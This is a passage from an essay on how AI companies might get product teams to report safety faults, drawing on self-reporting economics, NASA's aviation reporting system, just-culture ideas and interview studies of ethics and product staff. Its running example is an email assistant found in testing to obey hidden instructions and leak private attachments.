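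The discount for self-reporting has to be much larger than most people would probably guess. If the penalty is 100 and the chance of detection is 20%, a rule-breaker who stays silent faces an average penalty of 20. Halving the penalty for those who report would mean a certain 50, so the rule-breaker stays silent. Kaplow and Shavell believe real discounts are often too small for this reason. They also argue that the discount should shrink as evidence accumulates, from 80 when the chance of detection is 20% to 10 when it is 90%. A product lead who reports a fault before anyone asks would then get far better treatment than one who reports it after the safety team has started reading the logs.

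When the scheme works perfectly, everyone who is guilty has already confessed. If an investigation can still wrongly find an innocent person guilty, then everyone punished for silence is innocent. A company that adopted such a scheme would need a good appeals process.

For the product lead, the main penalty is usually delay. Suppose reporting the email fault would delay the launch by a month, and hiding it carries a 20% chance of discovery. The penalty for being caught would have to be a delay of at least five months to make reporting the better choice. Few companies would hold up a launch that long over a concealed test result. But if the safety team could find half of all hidden results, a two-month penalty would be enough. If it could also help fix the fault in a week, the penalty would only need to be two weeks.

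This suggests that a powerful safety team should spend much of its effort on finding things out and being quick, rather than on heavier punishments. The analogy with fines is also limited, because a company can promise not to hold a fault against the product lead but can't waive the time needed to repair it.

Kaplow and Shavell wrote mainly about governments, but they note that employers can do the same with staff who admit to drug use or petty theft. They also say that some people stay silent even under a well-designed scheme, because they underestimate the chance of detection or the size of the penalty, or don't know that they have done anything wrong. Reports also take time to process. Nobody expects drivers to report their own illegal left turns, and a safety team that demanded a report of every trivial fault might spend most of its time processing them.

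Heavier penalties for silence can even reduce disclosure. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, models a seller who must pay the buyer damages if an investigator later discovers hidden information. In a wide range of cases, higher damages lead the seller to disclose less, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more when the seller stays silent. A safety team doesn't receive damages, so the result may not carry over directly. But something similar could happen if reviewers asked fewer questions before a launch because they relied on punishing people afterwards.

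### What regulators have tried

Since December 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for firms that report their own violations, under its Audit Policy. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes the terms. The EPA waives all of the part of the fine that is based on the violation's seriousness if the firm found the violation through a systematic audit, disclosed it within 10 days without prompting, corrected it within 60 days, took steps to prevent a repeat and cooperated throughout. It waives 75% of that part if the firm found the violation some other way but met the remaining conditions.

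The policy excludes repeated violations and any that caused, or may cause, serious harm. A regulator is understandably reluctant to forgive those, but as a result a firm gets no discount for reporting what the EPA most needs to know. A safety team that copied these terms might well have to exclude the email fault, since it could expose users' private files.

Twenty-one American states had gone further by 2000, passing laws that kept at least some findings from a firm's own audit out of court. Some also offered immunity for violations the firm had found and corrected. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* describes incentives ranging from modest reductions in penalties to complete immunity. Environmental groups called many of these protections a free pass, because a firm that expects forgiveness has less reason to prevent violations.

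The EPA's own evidence that the discounts work is weak. According to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, the agency published anecdotes and counts of disclosures, but as late as 2006 its only formal evaluation was a voluntary 1999 survey of a small number of companies that had reported violations. These companies were generally pleased with the policy. But the survey left out the firms that had kept quiet, whose behaviour the policy was meant to change, and it didn't examine why the others had reported. Those companies might have reported anyway, or reported only violations that the EPA was about to find.

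A large number of reports would not prove that a safety team is being told what it needs. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that firms might disclose their less severe violations to reduce inspections and so keep the worst ones hidden. Product teams could deceive a safety team in the same way if it judged itself by the number of faults they reported.

### Learning not to look

A costly environmental review by the Coors Brewing Company found that beer spilled during production at its brewery in Golden, Colorado, was giving off harmful and illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed this, the state health department sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that the department would never have known about the violations if Coors hadn't investigated itself.

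Other companies could learn from this not to look for problems or record them, which is the main objection to the second position. Kaplow and Shavell assume that people know what they have done. If people first have to run a test to find out, a penalty can discourage them from running it or writing down the result. An investigation creates records and may prompt an employee to tip off the regulator, so a firm that looks for problems is more likely to be caught than one that doesn't.

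Pfaff and Sanchirico use a model to show why ordinary fines lead firms to investigate themselves too little. In one example, a firm that has investigated has a 30% chance of being caught, and one that hasn't has a 15% chance. Suppose the harm is worth 100. A regulator who wants firms to repair everything worth repairing should set the fine at about 333, so that a firm that has investigated expects to pay 100, equal to the harm. But a firm that never investigated expects to pay only 50.

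Now suppose that investigating costs 20 and the repair costs 40. The firm ought to investigate, because it could prevent a harm of 100 for a total of 60. But it expects to pay only 50 if it stays ignorant, so it doesn't investigate. The incentive to investigate is even weaker if the repair might be expensive. A firm that investigated and found that the repair would cost 150 would leave the problem alone and expect to pay 100 instead of 50, on top of the 20 it had spent investigating.

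Doubling the fine for everyone doesn't solve this. Ignorant firms would then expect to pay 100, as they should, but firms that had investigated would expect to pay 200. Those firms would spend up to 200 to repair a harm of 100, and they would still be worse off for having investigated whenever the repair cost more than 100.

Pfaff and Sanchirico treat the firm as a single decision maker. In an AI company, the engineer who thinks of a test and the product lead whose schedule it would delay are different people, and this may make things worse. An engineer may be happy to run the test on hidden instructions, but the lead may assign them other work. If the test is never scheduled, the safety team has no refusal to investigate.

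### Charging more for ignorance

Pfaff and Sanchirico would keep fines but raise them for firms that haven't investigated. In the example, a firm that had investigated would still pay 333 if caught, but one that hadn't would pay about 667. Either firm would then expect to pay 100 if it left the harm in place. Investigating and repairing costs 60, less than the 100 the firm expects to pay for doing neither, so it investigates.

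This requires the regulator to know who investigated, and the EPA usually doesn't. But a safety team inside the same company, with a test register and access to the logs, can often see whether a product team tried to find a fault, even if it can't judge how hard the product team tried. The company could then treat a fault that honest testing missed much more leniently than the same fault in a product that nobody had tested.

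A regulator that can't see the effort directly can use clues, such as how the violation came to light. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's example, 70% of the investigating firms that get caught are caught through a revealing document, compared with 20% of the other firms that get caught. Both kinds of firm would expect to pay exactly the cost of the harm if the regulator charged 1⅓ times that cost when it found such a document and eight times when it didn't. (They write one third, but the calculation works only with 1⅓.) In an AI company, this would mean a lighter punishment for a product lead whose own test records revealed the fault. Teams would then have a reason to keep records, which they lose when people are punished on the basis of their own notes.

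Disclosure can also be a clue that a firm has looked for harms, since it can't report one it hasn't found. Suppose the fine is 100 for a harm the firm reports and 667 for one it doesn't. If a firm that has found a problem but not fixed it keeps quiet, it has a 30% chance of being fined and expects to pay 200, so it reports. A firm that never looked expects to pay 100. The regulator still has to inspect firms, because some will reasonably decide that looking isn't worthwhile and will have nothing to report. If it stopped checking them, the threat of a fine would soon lose its force.

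Under Pfaff and Sanchirico's last proposal, "inverse negligence", the regulator adds an extra fine when it finds a harm that the firm would have repaired if it had known about it. Criminal policy is usually harsher on a firm that knew of a problem and did nothing, whereas this rule punishes the firm for not knowing. If the email assistant leaked a user's files because of a fault that would have taken a day to fix, the product team would get an extra penalty for not having looked. If the fault was so hard to fix that the team would have left it in place even if it had known, the team would get only the normal penalty.

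To apply this rule, a safety team would need to know roughly how much work each kind of fault takes to repair, and which tests a careful team would have run. Identifying those tests is easier for a known weakness, such as hidden instructions in email, than for a new kind of model behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. Punishing a product team for missing something the safety team hadn't thought of either would not teach the product team where to look.

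## The view that reports should go to people who cannot punish

Adams and Ferreira's board has to be friendly because it both advises and monitors the chief executive. The economists also model a company with a separate board for each job. If the advisers keep what they hear to themselves, disclosure no longer raises the chance of a takeover. The chief executive then has no reason to hide the facts, and shareholders can make the monitoring board as independent as they like.

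The drawback is that the monitor knows less. In the earlier example, a single board that had the facts and took control would pick the project that is best for shareholders. A monitoring board without the facts would do harm by stepping in, because an advised chief executive would choose a project closer to the best one. The uninformed monitor would do better only if the bias were above about 0.18, rather than the 0.05 in the example.

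The email assistant's product lead might tell a trusted adviser that the assistant had leaked attachments in 6 of 200 attempts, and the safety team might approve the launch without hearing about the leaks. People who hold the third position therefore need a way to pass on the substance of a report without exposing the sender to punishment, as American aviation has done for fifty years.

### A regulator that pilots didn't trust

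On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots. According to the FAA's *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002 that argues for confidential reporting, there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

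The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces American flight rules, started a reporting programme in May 1975. It promised not to discipline people who promptly reported an incident, or anyone else involved in it. The promise excluded crimes, accidents, recklessness, wilful misconduct and gross negligence. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, this should have worked, because reporting removed the penalty.

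Pilots and controllers still didn't trust the 1975 programme. William Reynard, who directed the system that replaced it, recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that they had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules. Their past experience also gave them reason for distrust. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describes an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near misses, which ran from 1968 to 1971. After about a year the FAA withdrew its promise of immunity, and so few reports came in that it abandoned the scheme. Most aviation organisations opposed the 1975 programme.

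The FAA then asked the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) to collect the reports instead. NASA did research on aviation but had no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA paid for it and still offered the waiver of discipline.

The controllers' union, which was defending the system at the time, told Congress that the number of reports had risen about tenfold. This is perhaps the best evidence for the third position, because the recipient changed while the immunity stayed much the same. But NASA had also designed a procedure for removing names, and the main pilots' and controllers' organisations had agreed to recommend the system to their members.

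### How a report loses its name

The reporting form has a detachable strip for the reporter's name and contact details. In Reynard's account from the mid-1990s, a lawyer reads each report first. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, both with the reporter's name attached. NASA tells the reporter when this happens.

The other reports go to analysts, who are mostly retired pilots and controllers. An analyst who needs more detail can call the reporter, which would be impossible if reports were anonymous from the start. Eisenbraun found that about 16% of reports needed a call. The analyst then cuts off the strip, stamps it with the date and mails it back to the reporter. NASA also removes the names of other people and companies, and later destroys the original report.

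The reporter now holds the only proof of who sent the report. If the FAA later opens a case against a pilot, the pilot can produce the strip to claim immunity, but the FAA can't get the name from NASA. According to the NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, the system's director said that it had never broken a reporter's confidentiality after a million reports.

### What the promise covers

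Conditional immunity is a promise not to punish someone who reports an error, subject to stated exceptions. Reynard distinguishes two forms. Under "use immunity", the FAA can't use the report itself as evidence. Under "transactional immunity", the reporter escapes the penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation another way, such as from a controller who saw it on radar. Reynard thinks a reporting system could conceivably succeed without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity.

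The FAA can still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if all of these conditions hold, as NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists them:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

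The ten-day rule works a little like Kaplow and Shavell's shrinking discount, because a pilot can't put off reporting until it's clear whether the FAA will find out. It also gives pilots a selfish reason to report. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, observes that some send only a terse note that they strayed from their assigned altitude, apparently just to protect themselves. Others write in detail about dangers that involved no violation, and gain nothing from the waiver.

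### The fight over immunity in 1979

In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending transactional immunity. NASA would still keep names secret, but a pilot whose violation was discovered another way could no longer avoid punishment by having filed a report. Bond said in a speech, "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another."

Bond had some evidence. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while immunity blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. Bond also argued that the FAA already knew about most of the reported problems.

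The system's defenders disputed how much harm immunity did. John Burton, who chaired the responsible congressional subcommittee, said about 28% of the blocked actions had failed because the FAA didn't ask NASA in time whether a report existed, and he blamed FAA equipment or procedures for another 40%. NASA's staff checked about 3,300 FAA enquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. The waiver shouldn't have applied in 21 of those cases, but FAA staff seemed not to know the rules.

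Many pilots also misunderstood the proposal. Bond's plan would have kept the reports from the FAA, but the president of the main airline pilots' union warned that nobody would give detailed information and then let the FAA build a case against them. An AI company that changed the terms of a reporting scheme might have the same problem, since engineers would react to the new rules as they understood them.

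The two sides compromised. In July 1979 the waiver began to protect only the person who filed the report, instead of everyone involved. It excluded people with an earlier violation, and the FAA could still finish its investigation and record the result. The FAA also wrote use immunity into its regulations. Reynard thinks the narrower waiver probably saved the system, because the broad one would eventually have provoked the FAA into ending it.

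### Fifty years of reports

Reports grew from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, according to Corrie (1997), in *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, though NASA's figure of about 400 a month in the early days suggests a somewhat higher starting point. By NASA's count, the yearly total passed 50,000 in 2008 and reached 107,879 in 2019. It fell to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and recovered to 106,087 in 2023. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976.

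So the system clearly survived the narrowing of immunity in 1979, but its growth doesn't show that each pilot became more candid. After 1979 a co-pilot could no longer rely on the captain's report for immunity, so two people had reason to report the same mistake, as Eisenbraun expected. Airlines' own reporting programmes later began to forward their reports to the system. By 2010 it was receiving them from 149 programmes at 59 airlines, according to NASA (2010).

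### What happened when other rules changed

Denmark is probably the most striking case. In 2001 its parliament passed a law that protected pilots, controllers and other aviation staff from punishment for incidents they reported within 72 hours, with exceptions for accidents, sabotage and negligence due to drugs or alcohol. Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the new reports must have been about other, often smaller, events.

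But the law also made it an offence to fail to report an incident or to break a reporter's confidentiality, so the Danish rise is evidence for immunity and compulsion together. People who hold the second position could cite it as readily as those who hold the third.

A few years later, in July 2009, the FAA in the United States took air traffic controllers' names out of its official error reports, as AIN's *FAA Changes Controller Error Reporting* (2009) describes. It was also introducing a voluntary, non-punitive reporting programme for controllers, and software that automatically detected when aircraft near airports came too close to each other. Recorded errors rose by 53% in a year, from 1,234 to 1,887, according to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee.

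The FAA attributed the rise in reported errors mostly to better reporting. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later concluded that the rise was partly due to a real increase in errors, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. air traffic control errors spike* (2013). Because several things had changed at once, nobody could tell from the total how much each had contributed.

Automated detection affects controllers' incentive to report mistakes as well as the number recorded. If software will probably record a mistake anyway, a controller has less to gain from staying silent and may benefit from explaining it. Monitoring test logs could likewise increase voluntary reports at an AI company, in which case immunity would not be the only cause of the increase.

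### Why more reports can mean better safety

The number of reports a team sends is its number of faults multiplied by the share it reports. Suppose one product team has 20 faults and reports 80% of them, while another has 40 and reports 10%. The safer team sends 16 reports and the more dangerous one sends 4. An executive who ranked the teams by reports would punish the safer one, and both would send fewer reports the next year.

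Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, encountered this problem in hospitals. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compares medication errors in eight units of two hospitals. The rates of detected errors differed about tenfold between units, and were higher in units whose nurses gave their manager and working relationships better ratings.

Edmondson suspected that nurses in the better-led units were more willing to talk about mistakes. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates or the survey results, then observed the units and interviewed staff. The units this researcher judged more open tended to have more detected errors. In the less open units, nurses feared blame.

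Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew the true number of errors in each. The study compares how managers behaved, not what formal powers they had, so it doesn't show that a hospital should take away anyone's authority to discipline. But it suggests that the person a nurse worries about is often their own manager. Engineers who work under a product lead might be in the same position, and sending reports to an outsider would help them only if the lead couldn't find out.

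The number of reports also changes for reasons unrelated to safety or candour. After a manager restricted overtime, a New York control centre recorded 19 errors in one month, compared with 24 in all of the previous year, according to AVweb's *Error Reports (And Drama) Up At New York TRACON*. Many came through an anonymous tip line during the dispute. The FAA advises against using ASRS reports to measure trends, because most are unverified and many incidents go unreported. The reports are better for finding hazards to investigate. A safety team could use confidential reports in the same way, and run its own tests to measure how often a fault occurs.

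### Separating honest error from recklessness

Careful people stop reporting if a company punishes every error, but if it promises never to punish anyone who reports, a reckless person can avoid punishment by filing a report. Under a "just culture", people aren't punished for honest mistakes but remain accountable for reckless or deliberate acts. The psychologist James Reason popularised the idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997).

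Reason recommends a substitution test, in which the reviewer asks whether a different person with the same training might well have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual would achieve little, because the next person would probably make the same mistake.

An engineer who never thought to hide instructions in an email would pass this test in most companies, but a product lead who deleted the log of the 200 attempts would fail it. A product lead who repeats the attempts on a larger sample before telling anyone is harder to judge, and may not be sure afterwards whether they were doing good science or delaying the report.

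Someone therefore has to judge, and staff have to trust that person. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it is drawn. If the safety team that wants to stop a launch also decides whether the product lead was reckless, the lead still has much the same reason to stay quiet. A panel with an engineer from another product team might be easier to trust, though it could also be too lenient towards a colleague.

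The aviation exceptions define in advance some of the cases in which people who report lose protection. They also exclude accidents, so pilots lose protection in the cases with the worst outcomes, even if their error was an ordinary one. This matters less in aviation, where wreckage and flight recorders make a crash hard to hide, than it would at an AI company, where a leak of private files from a product can go unnoticed for months. A company that copied the accident exception would remove the incentive to report the incidents it was least likely to discover by itself.

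Companies can also earn immunity from the FAA, but they have to do more than pilots to get it. According to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021), a company must report an inadvertent violation immediately after detecting it and before the FAA learns of it by other means, stop the violation at once, and propose a full repair with a follow-up audit. Under similar terms, a product lead who reported the email fault could avoid any mark on their record but would still have to fix the assistant.

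### Who acts on a report

NASA can't order changes, so it sends alerts to those who can, and the results depend on them. In one case, controllers at Las Vegas told a pilot flying at night to descend to 3,500 feet at the pilot's discretion, over ground where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure.

Warnings didn't always get through. Analysts noticed that skilled pilots had nearly lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when following at the prescribed distance. Tamuz recounts that the reports didn't reach the right people at the FAA, and that no one took corrective action until the turbulence had caused several accidents. Much as with the two boards, the information stayed with people who couldn't act on it.

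Removing names also makes some problems harder to fix. NASA deletes the airline's name from reports, so nobody can use its data to find a fault in one airline's procedures. Airlines have dealt with this by running their own programmes. At American Airlines, a committee from management, the pilots' union and the FAA looked at confidential reports. It could send a pilot for more training, rewrite an unclear procedure or press for a change in the rules. By 2021, 262 operators ran 767 programmes under the same scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program.

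These committees include the regulator, so the airlines have not fully separated reporting from enforcement. They rely on an agreement that reports lead to correction, not punishment. According to the paper that makes the case for ASRS, staff in such internal programmes may hold back for fear of legal liability, and a company may suppress information that makes it look bad. Unless the company shares its reports, others also learn nothing from them, which is how TWA's pilots missed United's warning.

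Reporting to people who cannot punish is also harder in an AI company because a report can concern a launch that hasn't happened yet. A pilot files a report after the flight, so NASA can spend several days removing names without making that flight any more dangerous. The product lead's report is about a launch two weeks away. Whoever receives it must either tell the safety team, which may delay the launch, or stay silent and let a dangerous product ship. A delay is the main harm the product lead risks by reporting, and keeping the report anonymous does not prevent it.

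Confidential reporting therefore seems to work best in AI companies for incidents after launch, near misses in finished tests, and faults that several products may share. For a single fault in a product about to ship, the company probably still needs to require tests and let a safety team see the results.

### Whether anonymity survives in a small company

NASA estimated around 2010 that about 850,000 people might report to its system. After NASA removes the names, a report of a missed altitude at a busy airport could have come from any of thousands of pilots. But only an engineer, the product lead and perhaps two or three colleagues know about the email test, so a report of "6 in 200 attempts, private attachments" would identify its source even without a name.

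The FAA had a milder version of this problem in 2009, when it removed controllers' names from error reports. This hid their identities from headquarters, but the colleagues and supervisors they saw every day still knew who had been involved, partly so that the facility could arrange training.

A small company could make reports vaguer to protect the people who file them, but engineers need the details to repair the fault. A report that says only "An assistant sometimes obeys instructions in documents" is of little use to them. The company could instead send reports to an outside body that pools them from many companies, which would make each reporter harder to identify. But it would then be sharing descriptions of unpatched weaknesses, which would be valuable to attackers and might be valuable to competitors.

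For most AI companies, a promise about how reports may be used is likely to matter more than anonymity. The company could forbid managers to use a report in performance reviews, and let someone outside the product group check later promotions and dismissals for retaliation. Employees will trust such a promise only as far as the company has kept earlier ones, and the FAA's broken promise on near misses was still hurting the agency years later.

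### Proposals for AI

NASA now runs a similar system for railways, and American health care, firefighting and cybersecurity have built their own. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim use nine cases from safety-critical industries to work out what an AI system of this kind would need. They make separate decisions of who receives reports, whether reporters stay anonymous and whether reporting is compulsory. A government could, for example, require companies to report serious harm to a regulator and let engineers voluntarily report near misses to an agency with no enforcement powers.

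*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, is about people outside the company who find flaws in AI systems. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and better ways to pass a report to every company whose systems might share the flaw. Passing reports between companies would address the gap that the TWA crash exposed. But protection from lawsuits wouldn't much help an engineer inside a company who worries about a manager's reaction or a promotion.

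California's SB-53, passed in 2025, partly separates receiving reports from enforcement. Large frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, while the attorney general enforces the law. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office may pass them to other state agencies, and developers get no immunity in return for reporting. The law also sets a high threshold for reporting, which the email fault would almost certainly not meet, so the product lead could still decide whether to mention it. The law separately protects employees who report dangers, which is closer to whistleblowing.

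None of these proposals fully recreates what NASA offered pilots: a recipient with no power over them, a person who could call back with questions, and a written promise from the enforcer about what it would not do. A company could build an internal version without waiting for a law. Engineers might report to a small office under the board. The office would remove names before passing faults to the safety team, and tell all staff what changed as a result. Reynard considered this feedback essential because people eventually stop sending reports if they never hear what happened to them.

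## Why product teams in technology companies withhold information

Interviews inside technology companies suggest that a product lead with a launch in two weeks may fail to pass on information because they aren't thinking about the safety team at all. Much of the argument so far assumes that product teams distrust safety teams, as the pilots who kept quiet distrusted the FAA, and that a product lead considers what the safety team will do with the news before deciding whether to share it.

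The two explanations call for different remedies. If product teams keep quiet because they fear the safety team will block their work, a company should make the safety team less strict or protect people who report. If they keep quiet because safety work isn't part of anyone's goals, making the safety team less strict could remove what little reason they had to respond to it.

One way to tell the explanations apart is to look at safety teams with almost no power. If policing were the main reason product teams withhold information, they should tell these safety teams a good deal.

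### Teams that could not block anything

Product teams in technology companies don't seem to withhold information. Most of the AI ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed between February and July 2023 had little authority over products. Even so, 16 of the 26 said they had to build personal relationships to find out what product teams were doing. One belonged to a team that had its own managers, engineers and designers but no product, so the team had to look around the company for products to work on. An applied researcher on a new team relied on "folk knowledge" to learn which systems the team could audit.

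Ethics teams' access depended on which product staff happened to be interested. Those who let ethics teams in often cared about fairness and had time to answer questions. An applied scientist at a company with fairly established practices had recently worked with several product teams, and each had brought the ethics team in at a different stage and shared a different amount of information. Product teams have little to fear from a reviewer whose findings won't matter. Before one major launch, the same scientist was given three months and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

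The secret launch dates and the unrepresentative test connection also come from this study. Each rests on one person's account, and neither is clearly a case of hiding something from the ethics team. Ahlawat and colleagues link the secrecy about dates to pressure to release quickly, and the poor test access to product teams' reluctance to spend money on testing tools. A company may also keep a launch date from most of its staff so that competitors don't hear of it.

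Silence was common even before most companies had safety teams. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews from late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on responsible AI. Fourteen of them worked alone, and 11 did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. They were unlikely to be seen as police, but many said that responsible AI could be a "taboo topic" in their organisation. One recalled being asked "Whose job is this?" after raising it.

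Some product managers don't know that the safety team exists, so fear of it can't explain why they withhold information. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six people are too few to generalize from, and they were the researchers' own contacts.

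So product teams can withhold information even when no one polices them. Policing may still make them withhold more, since strong safety teams may hear even less than weak ones. These studies include few strong teams to compare.

Changes over time are slightly better evidence of why product teams withhold information. Ahlawat and colleagues report that some product teams that had been willing to work with ethics staff stopped when economic pressure grew. Companies were cutting ethics teams at about that time, so it is very unlikely that the product teams stopped because ethics staff had gained the power to block their work.

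### What product teams get rewarded for

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The interviewees generally found product teams "agreeable" and met resistance mainly when a request threatened a launch. One former ethics worker recalled product teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch," but said nobody had been antagonistic.

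Product teams often made this worse by consulting ethics staff only after they had trained the model, when any serious suggestion would cause a delay. One ethics worker thought much earlier contact would remove most of the anger, and wondered why product teams waited so long.

A product team that tells a safety team something late is withholding information, but perhaps only because the launch plan included no earlier meeting. Timing may also affect whether the product team sees the safety team as police. A reviewer who asks for different training data seems like an adviser while the product is still an idea, but like an obstacle two weeks before launch, even if the reviewer's powers haven't changed.

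Companies also steer product teams by a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users. Someone who had worked in trust and safety was advised early on that if the chief executive ever made fairness one of those numbers, it would change everything. At a company that made its money from user engagement, an intern had to look for proof that leaving harmful material alone would cost more than restricting it. The company's data systems weren't well suited to the work, and the intern never saw strong enough proof because nobody had collected the evidence, not because anyone had withheld it.

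Frequent reorganisations break the personal contacts that ethics staff rely on. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier projects had tried. A product engineer who used to message the safety team about anything odd may move to another group, and the messages stop even though nobody decided to withhold information.

Product managers give a similar account. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, January 2025, revised June 2026) draws on interviews with 25 product managers and a survey of 303 people in product roles. One interviewee said that promotions and rewards were "very tied to shipping stuff".

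The survey asked what made it hard to use generative AI responsibly, and respondents could tick several answers. The most common ones were:

- 76.6% chose a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like.
- 46.2% chose a lack of resources or tools.
- 39.3% chose a lack of training.
- 37.0% chose a lack of incentives.

On these figures, confusion is more common than bad incentives. A product lead who doesn't know what responsible work involves may not know which test results are worth mentioning.

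There are reasons to be cautious about these figures, though. The 76.6% and the 27.4% who ticked "none" add up to 104%, so at least 12 people must have contradicted themselves, unless one of the numbers is wrong. Fewer than half of the respondents described themselves as product managers, and only about a fifth worked in information technology. Some may have been thinking about their own use of a chatbot at work rather than a product they were building.

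The list of possible answers also didn't include fear that a reviewer would block a launch, so the survey can't rule out that product staff worry about policing.

### Assuming that someone else knows

Some of the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed, usually at larger companies, believed that another team was already making sure the company used AI responsibly. One described "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". The lead of the email assistant might likewise assume that the safety team already tests for hidden instructions, and see no need to tell it about 6 failures in 200 attempts.

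If so, making a safety team larger and more visible could lead product teams to tell it less, even if nobody fears it. From outside, this would look much like the effect of policing. To fix it, the company would need to tell product teams what the safety team doesn't check, rather than take away the safety team's veto.

Each group also tends to think the decision belongs to someone else. Engineers, designers and ethics staff describe product managers as the gatekeepers of a launch. The product managers in this study saw themselves as upholding standards set by senior leaders, and expected those leaders to settle ethical questions. A test result can get lost when everyone involved thinks it is someone else's responsibility.

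Four of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had no ethics role. One of them, a director at a large technology company, had never consulted its fairness team. He said that each product team had its own standards and that ethical problems "rarely surface" because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He bristled at the question, perhaps because he disliked outside checks, or only because he disliked the suggestion that he needed them.

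People also fail to pass on information because they don't realise it matters. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) spoke to 23 practitioners from 17 companies about how different roles work together for *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*. Engineers and data scientists tended to judge a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers thought more about what customers would notice. One participant found that some colleagues didn't know an AI system could do harm by how it depicts groups of people. Such colleagues might see a stereotyped image in a test and see no reason to report it.

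Companies rarely rewarded the work of bridging these gaps. One product manager used regular team meetings to go through the model's error rates for each use with the whole team. A machine learning engineer wrote a short course on fairness in their spare time. Others faced impatient colleagues. When a designer scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether they didn't already have the answer from the last one.

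The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues found the same friction in many other studies. Technical staff often lack training in explaining the results of a fairness audit to designers, managers or compliance staff. People with backgrounds in law, ethics or design struggle to turn a policy into instructions engineers can follow. Generative AI has made these problems worse, because staff find it harder to say what a fair output would be when a system can produce almost anything.

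Sometimes the product team doesn't have the information either. A company that builds its product on another company's model may know little about the training data or the biases in it, and several product managers complained to Smith and colleagues about this. A safety team in such a company could have a good relationship with the product team and still not learn what the supplier didn't disclose.

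### Resentment at being told what is right

Some of the evidence fits the policing explanation. One engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams resented attempts to tell them "what's right on our platform". A few product teams made decisions about ethics without consulting the ethics team, sometimes through poor organisation and sometimes because they believed they knew their own systems best. Ethics staff then had to repair or rebuild some of their solutions.

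This is the closest the study comes to the claim that interference makes people stop sharing. But the ethics staff generally couldn't overrule anyone. The product teams resented hearing opinions from people they thought knew less about the product, and they could resent a purely advisory team for the same reason. Taking away a safety team's veto might therefore do little to get product engineers to share more if they think the team doesn't understand the product.

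Ali and colleagues heard about other defensive reactions. Some people on product teams acknowledged a criticism passive-aggressively and said they wouldn't act on it. Others tried to hand all the work back to the ethics staff, who didn't understand the model well enough to do it alone. Some assumed that any fairness measure would make their model less accurate, so ethics staff had to calm that fear before asking for anything.

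Product teams can disagree with an ethics team openly, without withholding information. The applied scientist who had three months before a launch also worked on a generative AI product whose ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The ethics team knew exactly what was in dispute. The product team considered the feature a selling point and refused, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system.

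One product manager in the study by Smith and colleagues objected to blocking without help, saying it is a disaster for the company if "you stop people from shipping stuff" and don't tell them how to move forward. Similarly, in the friendly-board model, a chief executive confides in a board only if its advice is worth having.

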